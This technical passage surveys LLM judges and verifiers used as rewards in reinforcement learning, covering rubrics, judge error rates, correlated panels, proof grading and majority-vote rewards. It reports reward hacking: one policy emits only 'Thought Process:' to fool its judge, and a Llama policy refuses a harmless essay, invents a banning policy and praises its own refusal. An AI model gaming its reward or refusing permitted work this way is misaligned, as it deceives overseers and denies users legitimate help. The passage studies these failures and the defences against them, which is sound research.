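Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether they can use ibuprofen for a sprained ankle. A small rubric might have four items:

| Item | Weight | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | Yes |
| Advises asking a pharmacist and names a warning sign of bleeding | +3 | No, it names no warning sign |
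| Suggests resting and icing the ankle | +2 | Yes |
| Claims that a few days of ibuprofen is safe | −4 | No |

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, scores an answer by adding up the weights of the rubric items it meets and dividing by the total positive weight. This answer earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If it also made the false claim about safety, it would earn 0.3.

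Mahmoud and colleagues give a different formula, which also gives credit for each negative item the answer avoids and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. The same answer then earns (5 + 2 + 4) / 14 = 0.79. An empty answer would earn 4 / 14 = 0.29, compared with zero under HealthBench's rule. (Their own rubrics had only positive weights, so this problem did not arise.)

If the judge overlooks the missing warning sign and credits the second item, it makes a verdict error that raises the HealthBench reward from 0.7 to 1. The rubric also has a specification gap, because an answer could meet every positive item, add two pages of irrelevant or mistaken advice, and still earn full marks.

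### How often judges are wrong

In the MATH-500 comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, the language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Judges make both kinds of mistake with rubrics too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a rubric item in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and wrongly refused credit in 6.8%. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did much better, with 4.8% and 3.2% in medicine. The rubric figures are shares of all verdicts, so they are not comparable with the MATH-500 figures, which are shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

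Testing a judge on ordinary answers doesn't reveal its worst errors. Zhao and colleagues gave judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:". They tried each one on thousands of questions from five benchmarks.

| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
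| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But a standard accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because on 500 ordinary answers Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did (kappa of 0.88 versus 0.90).

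Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance of the empty responses from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics, which supports this idea. The drop was smaller on open-ended questions, from 62.3% to 50.1%, but a judge often needs to see those questions to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

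### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Extra judges help little when they make the same mistakes, as Iyengar's majority votes showed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that 100 people chose most often.

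The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here k is the number of judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

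The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

The same arithmetic applies to a pair of judges that each accept 20% of wrong answers. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 4%. With a correlation of 0.391, both accept 0.2² + 0.391 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 10.3%. The second judge then rejects about half of the wrong answers the first one accepts, instead of four-fifths.

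Judges from different companies were still correlated. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason in writing raised the average correlation to 0.456 and cut the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

Many of Kohli's sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings that the models share. But the panel still had only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, where one of two answers is definitely better. The practical loss was smaller there because the panel was right 92.7% of the time, though the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time.

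### Training against a judge

Zhao and colleagues discovered the empty responses when one of their own training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four attempts at each, and using Qwen2.5-72B as a judge to compare the attempts with reference answers. The trained model's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the rest were similar openers. The judge accepted about 90% of all these outputs. A small penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the collapse.

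A vulnerable judge doesn't always ruin the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite ten runs on mathematics problems, five of which collapsed, mostly into empty answers. They also report results from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which planted eight biases in rubric judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer to find biases that were less related to the task. These results fit the earlier finding that an error does the most harm when the policy can find and repeat it.

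In March 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against. Their reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and they used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, were trained to predict the score directly. The main reasoning judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were trained first to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. Each judge supplied the reward for training three small policies, and the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

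Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually received high rewards from that judge while its score from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak reference score, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented the decline.

Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to the reference judge, and their scores rose sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had stopped doing the tasks. When asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, it refused and claimed that a platform policy banned such writing. It then added text that appeared to mark the end of its response, praised the refusal and invented a policy that prohibited the request. All 100 outputs the researchers inspected used this strategy. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn about the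 trick did not stop it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy won 89.6% of its comparisons, while Gemini 2.5 won 85.2%.

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not predict these results. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (0.878 against 0.859), but only the reasoning judge produced policies that scored well with the reference judge. Imitating the reference judge's reasoning seems to have been essential, because reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone led to the same decline as non-reasoning ones. This may be because the smaller judges also learned the reference judge's blind spots, so the tricks that fooled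 them could fool the reference judge too.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they examined the rubric items for which the model had just begun to earn credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if three frontier models, acting as separate judges, all rejected it.

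The share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% with the weak medical judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end of training.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of an item, as in the warfarin example, where the answer left out a warning sign. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a matching topic instead of the specific point.

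The strong judge removed most of the verdict errors, but the rubrics were also faulty. Frontier judges preferred the trained medical model to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

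The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to checking facts or avoiding faults. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead someone. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The weighting is a plausible explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by changing the weights. They also ran each setting only once, and no physicians compared the final answers.

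### The case for cheap judges

In September 2026, Plesner and colleagues argued in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that a cheap judge can train a policy nearly as well as an expensive one. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with up to 12 different judges. Three frontier models then graded the trained policies.

Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, was the best compromise between cost and quality. Policies trained with it scored on average one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison, and grading with it cost 98.8% less than with the frontier models. In a test on medical prompts, grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. A rule that picked the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy saved 99.7%, but the average gap in scores rose to 2.7 points. On the mixed medical test, the gap was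 6.2 points, and the policy achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

The researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results, so it may not be the best choice for another project. Because of the cost, they never trained a policy with the frontier judges, so the study doesn't show how much better such a policy might have been.

A cheap judge's accuracy only roughly predicted whether it would work in training. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had F1 scores of about 0.76 for agreement with the frontier judges (F1 combines false acceptances and false rejections into one measure). The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma as the judge was among the best, but the one judged by Qwen3 8B, its own starting model, ended below its starting score.

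These results are compatible with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, partly because a cheap judge isn't necessarily weak. In their comparison, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier panel on 90.4% of medical verdicts, compared with 82.9% for GPT-4o-mini.

The two studies also measure success differently. Plesner and colleagues' frontier judges grade answers with rubrics from the same benchmarks as the training rubrics. This can show whether a cheap judge's wrong verdicts harmed the policy, but not whether the rubrics themselves are faulty. A policy that padded its answers to meet more rubric items could score well on this measure and still lose a comparison made without rubrics. In this study, a judge is therefore "good enough" if it teaches the policy to satisfy the rubric.

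### Reducing the damage

**Hardening the judge** means training it on attempts that might fool it. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it NO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. The share of the ten empty responses it accepted fell on average from 12.6% to 0.1%, and its agreement with human graders was 0.90. A judge trained on the ordinary examples alone accepted only 1.1%, so most of the improvement came from those examples.

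They did not train a policy against the hardened judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that did, using a different hardening method. The average number of false acceptances per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had collapsed before did so again. However, a new search found tokens that made the hardened judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers.

A verdict is more reliable when it comes from running or inspecting the product. In the Python experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues got better policies by running the tests than by having a judge predict the results. The Qwen Team's judge of web pages was also harder to exploit when it operated the page in a browser. No similar check exists for most medical advice or essays.

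**Checklists** replace one overall judgement with several narrow ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies. The quality of the list matters. In another study they cite, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained with rubrics written using a reference answer, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without one. Showing a rubric to a judge that still gives a single score may not prevent policies from exploiting the judge. When Liu and colleagues did this with their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, its agreement with the reference judge rose from 0.878 to 0.897, but policies still learned to exploit it.

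**Auditing the policy's outputs** can show when to stop training. An auditing agent that could not see the judge flagged all six hacked runs in the experiment with planted biases. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no other model. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate the probability it would assign to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises while the policy is learning to satisfy the rubric. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier judges' score, while the weak judges' rewards were still rising at the end. The measure can't detect a bad rubric.

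**Combining a model's score with a rule-based check** can correct some of the errors of both. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically. Three rule-based checkers accepted almost no wrong answers but only 10% to 68% of the right ones. A reward model, at its most lenient setting, accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

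Their method uses the rule to set a range and the reward model to choose a value within it. Let s be the reward model's score, rescaled from 0 to 1 among the attempts at the same question with the same rule verdict:

reward after a fail = −α + 2αs

reward after a pass = 1 − β + 2βs

If α and β are both 0.1, failing attempts receive rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and passing attempts receive rewards between 0.9 and 1.1. A failing attempt therefore always receives a lower reward than a passing one, whatever the reward model's scores.

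The reward model still has a lot of influence when the rule rejects every attempt at a question. With the rule alone, the policy would learn nothing from such a group, but the reward model gives the attempts different scores. This helps if the rule has wrongly rejected some right answers. If every answer really is wrong, the policy learns only to get higher scores from the reward model. A small α does little to limit this if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, as basic GRPO does.

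A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 66.3 on problems with hard-to-check answers, compared with 57.1 when trained with the rule alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. A language model did the final grading because rules could not grade those answers reliably.

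## What improves when only part of the goal is checked

Final-answer checks, test suites and rubrics each cover only part of what people want from a piece of work. Many people expect AI to become very good at the part with a reliable check and lag behind on the rest.

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave this view its best-known form in 2025. As Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, puts it, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The law sets five conditions:

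- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions to one problem can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

Preparation can make a task easier to verify. A competition problem becomes trivial to check once somebody has written an answer key, for example.

Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 also fit the law. But Wei also says a benchmark that failed these conditions would struggle to become popular. The solved benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about tasks without a good check, because few people were measuring progress on those tasks.

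The condition about quality also matters a lot, since a fast and accurate check can still leave a large specification gap. Mathematics is a good place to test the effects of such a gap, because a final answer is easy to check but the argument behind it is not.

### Checking only the final answer

A final-answer checker extracts the answer from the model's text, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. It rarely accepts a wrong answer. Its usual mistake is to reject a right answer written in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of right answers.

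Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured these rejections without human graders by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewritten answer must therefore be an error.

| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison from DeepSeek's mathematics code | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
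| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

Xin scored each checker only on the forms it claims to handle, so the four percentages don't cover exactly the same rewrites. They also aren't error rates for a real training run, because models add stray full stops less often than Xin did. But the results depend heavily on settings that papers rarely report. The last two rows show the same software library under two settings, which gave different results on about half of the rewrites.

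Xin also found one kind of wrong answer that the second checker in the table systematically accepts. The checker tolerates a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller.

Rejecting right answers mostly just slows learning. The more serious limit is that the checker never looks at the reasoning.

### Right answers with flawed proofs

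In early 2025, the best models did about as well as top human contestants on math competitions that ask only for a numerical answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 of these models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs. Each model tried each problem four times, and former olympiad contestants graded the proofs, with a maximum of 42 points across the six problems.

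The best model, a May update of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. The graders mostly found faulty logic, including crucial steps treated as trivial. Models also generalized from patterns in small cases, which is a decent way to guess a number but doesn't prove that the pattern always holds. Their answers almost never indicated that an attempt had failed.

Some mistakes looked like side effects of answer-based training. Many models put a final answer in a box even though most of the problems didn't ask for one. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly found that the solution was all even numbers, but then reasoned its way to boxing only the number 2.

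However, USAMO problems are also harder than the ones these models had scored highly on, so the low scores don't isolate the effect of asking for a proof. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, made a fairer comparison by grading the reasoning behind correct final answers on the same problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores on answers alone, but requiring a valid proof as well cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

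A model that is good at answers may or may not be good at proofs. *IMProofBench* (2025) found a correlation of 0.51 between scores for final answers and human grades for proofs on 40 research-level questions. Checking answers therefore gives real but incomplete information about reasoning.

### Training on graded proofs

One remedy is to reward the proof itself. Without Lean, this requires a grader that can read ordinary mathematical prose, and early AI graders did this poorly. In Petrov and colleagues' study, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while human graders gave them 0.9.

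AI graders improved quickly. In the Open Proof Corpus of over 5,000 proofs, pairs of human judges agreed on whether a proof was correct 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 89.3% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 6% under the same assumption. Both error estimates are too low if people and models tend to overlook the same errors.

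In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a training loop around such a grader. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed), and a verifier learned to predict these scores. But the verifier could still earn full reward if it gave a bad proof a low score and invented the reason. The team therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the faults the verifier listed were real. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's explanations, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

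The policy then had to write a proof and grade it. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the policy's grade matches the verifier's and the faults it reports are real. A policy that writes a worthless proof earns 0 if it grades the proof as perfect and 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails. This scoring targets the bluffing that Petrov and colleagues saw.

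The trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. Producing them took a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof, followed by up to 16 rounds of revision.

It is hard to say how much of this came from rewarding proofs, because the model also had a newer base and a much larger search than the models in the USAMO test, and the paper includes no matching run that rewarded only answers. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, point out that others had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems by putting publicly available models through repeated checking and revision. Those models evidently already had some of the ability to write proofs, and good checking helped them use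 it.

Moshkov and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with a similar proof reward, but left out the part for self-assessment. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The official human graders gave full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The system's own verifiers and a separate jury of models both estimated about 32 points. The whole difference came from the two failed problems, where both gave more credit than the human graders did.

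Two points is a small error, but the model graders' agreement is a bad sign for training, because a policy could learn to write the kind of flawed proof that they all overrate. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), which used DeepSeekMath-V2 for its reward, acknowledges that grading whole proofs is more vulnerable to the judge's quirks than checking answers. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a jury of three models graded the 2026 USAMO proofs, but the researchers still reviewed every solution themselves afterwards.

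### Whether the gains carry over

Incomplete checks would matter much less if training on checkable tasks also improved everything else, and two studies from 2025 suggest that some of the gains carry over. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning improved the model in other areas too, whereas training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at general tasks. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, compared six domains. Training on other domains improved performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, but logic puzzles, simulation and tables mostly needed training of their own.

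A higher score elsewhere doesn't prove that a skill has carried over, though. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems using several kinds of reward, then tested them on other tasks. The comparison wasn't designed as a test of transfer, but it works well as one. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

| Reward during mathematics training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Writing programs | Following instructions | Many subjects (MMLU-Pro) |
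|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.2 | 4.6 | 40.6 | 44.0 |
| Correct answers | 75.1 | 12.8 | 41.5 | 45.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 71.0 | 18.4 | 42.7 | 43.8 |
| Partly random | 60.7 | 22.0 | 38.6 | 43.9 |

Training only on mathematics with correct rewards nearly tripled the share of programming tasks solved. But of the three trained models, the one given partly random rewards scored lowest on mathematics and highest on programming, which better mathematical reasoning can't explain. More likely, the untrained model often failed to finish its answer or put it in the right form, and almost any reinforcement learning fixes some of this. The random rewards that raised Qwen's mathematics scores are a similar case.

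On the other two tests, correct rewards changed little. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions, but its score for doing so fell from 54.4% to 50.2%. Training can also harm performance well beyond the training task. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with an unreliable answer checker cut the same Llama model's score on a general science test from 73.9% to 43.9%.

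The evidence for writing is weaker. When OpenAI launched o1-preview in 2024, it reported that people preferred the model to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks such as personal writing. The two models differed in more than their reasoning training, so the comparison only hints at the effect of that training.

When only some qualities of a piece of work are checked, the others don't reliably improve. About half of the AI patches that passed their tests weren't good enough for maintainers to merge, and training on medical rubrics made answers more complete but much less concise. Wei's law predicts fast progress on checkable tasks, and that prediction has good support. People often infer from it that nothing else improves, which is too strong, but improvement in what isn't checked can't be assumed.

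### New abilities or more reliable ones

A related dispute concerns whether RLVR teaches a model anything new, even on the tasks it checks. Researchers study this with pass@k, which is coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is right) after k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a question and c of them are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With k = 1, it measures how reliable the model is. With a large k, it measures how many questions the model can solve at all.

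Pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one question 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@100 has fallen from 93% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Across mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) grew. The paper concludes that current RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

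One objection is that a model given a few hundred attempts can reach the right number by luck, which a final-answer check can't detect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and a language model judged its reasoning valid. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent mathematics competitions, even when both were allowed many attempts. The judge's errors affect this result, but it shows that part of the dispute is about how attempts are checked.

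Another objection is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The model learned to solve some tasks that its base model had failed on every attempt. But on some mathematics benchmarks, its pass@k at large k was no better than the base model's, or was worse.

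These results are compatible if the outcome depends on the task and the training. Where the base model already finds solutions sometimes, RLVR mainly makes them more frequent, and it can displace rare ones. On unfamiliar tasks, long training can lead to solutions that the base model almost never produced. Even then, GRPO has to start from something the model can occasionally do.

A solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts is useless to someone who asks a question once, but it is enough for a long search with a strict checker such as Lean. The distinction therefore matters more for such a search, where a policy that no longer produces unusual ideas is a worse starting point.

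### When the model supplies its own check

Many questions have no answer key. An easy substitute is to sample a group of attempts and reward those that give the most common answer. This majority-vote reward requires nothing from outside the model.

Using the most common answer as the answer key can work well at first. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the most common answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were right. This can happen because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 7, and of ten attempts, three give 12, one gives 7 and the other six give six different wrong numbers. The most common answer, 12, becomes the key, so three wrong attempts pass and the right one fails. The other six correctly fail, so 60% of the rewards are correct even though the key is wrong.

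On questions where the most common answer is right, the vote is as good as a real key. Training then makes single attempts behave more like the vote, which is usually more accurate. In that study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2% after it trained on the competition's own questions without their answers. (This model had probably seen some of those questions before, so the size of the gain is doubtful.)

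The same process later makes the reward unreliable. If training on the wrong key continues until nine of the ten attempts say 12, at most one of the ten rewards can be right. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another run, the share of correct attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. One group found that, on large training sets, every reward of this kind that it studied eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

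Average scores can stay flat or rise for a while even as models lose the ability to solve some problems. In one study, three models trained on majority votes stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and newly solved only 0.7%, while pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, stayed flat or rose.

Chen and colleagues' method, JURY-RL, adds an outside check on the answer chosen by vote. The policy attempts a problem eight times, and the vote picks one answer. Other models translate the problem and that answer into Lean and try to prove that the answer is right. If they succeed, the attempts that gave that answer earn the reward. This takes one verification per group of eight attempts instead of one per distinct answer.

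If the proof fails, the answer may still be right, so the method uses a fallback that sets the majority answer aside and favours the more popular of the remaining ones. Suppose five attempts give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, and Lean can't confirm 12. By the paper's formula, after GRPO's usual scaling, each 15 gets an advantage of +1.20, the 9 gets −2.26 and each 12 gets −0.03. Chen and colleagues describe this as penalizing the majority, but at their settings that penalty is close to zero and the rarest answer is penalized most.

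Qwen3-1.7B averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks with this method, 35.56 with true answers and 32.64 with plain majority voting. With the Lean check but no reward after a failed proof, it scored 33.48, so the check accounts for less than a third of the improvement over majority voting and the fallback reward accounts for the rest. The method matched true answers on Qwen2.5-7B, at 43.90 for both, and slightly beat them on Llama-3.2-3B.

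These figures may be imprecise. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that rewards the majority answer whether the proof succeeds or fails, which makes its formula identical to plain majority voting. Yet it scored 28.26, over four points lower than plain majority voting, and on Qwen2.5-7B the gap was seven points. Unless the code differs from the formula, two runs of the same method can differ by that much, so a difference of 0.16 points means very little.

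The Lean check accepted some wrong answers because translating a problem into Lean can change it. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% of those accepted by a language model acting as judge. However, the language model accepted more of the right answers (96.1% against 88.0%).

Other kinds of limited outside help also work. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers obtained correct answers for 20% of the training problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random. In another study, only 25% to 39% of the answers that an outside tool approved were right. Using the tool's verdicts to give some votes more weight still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every answer it rejected made the results worse.
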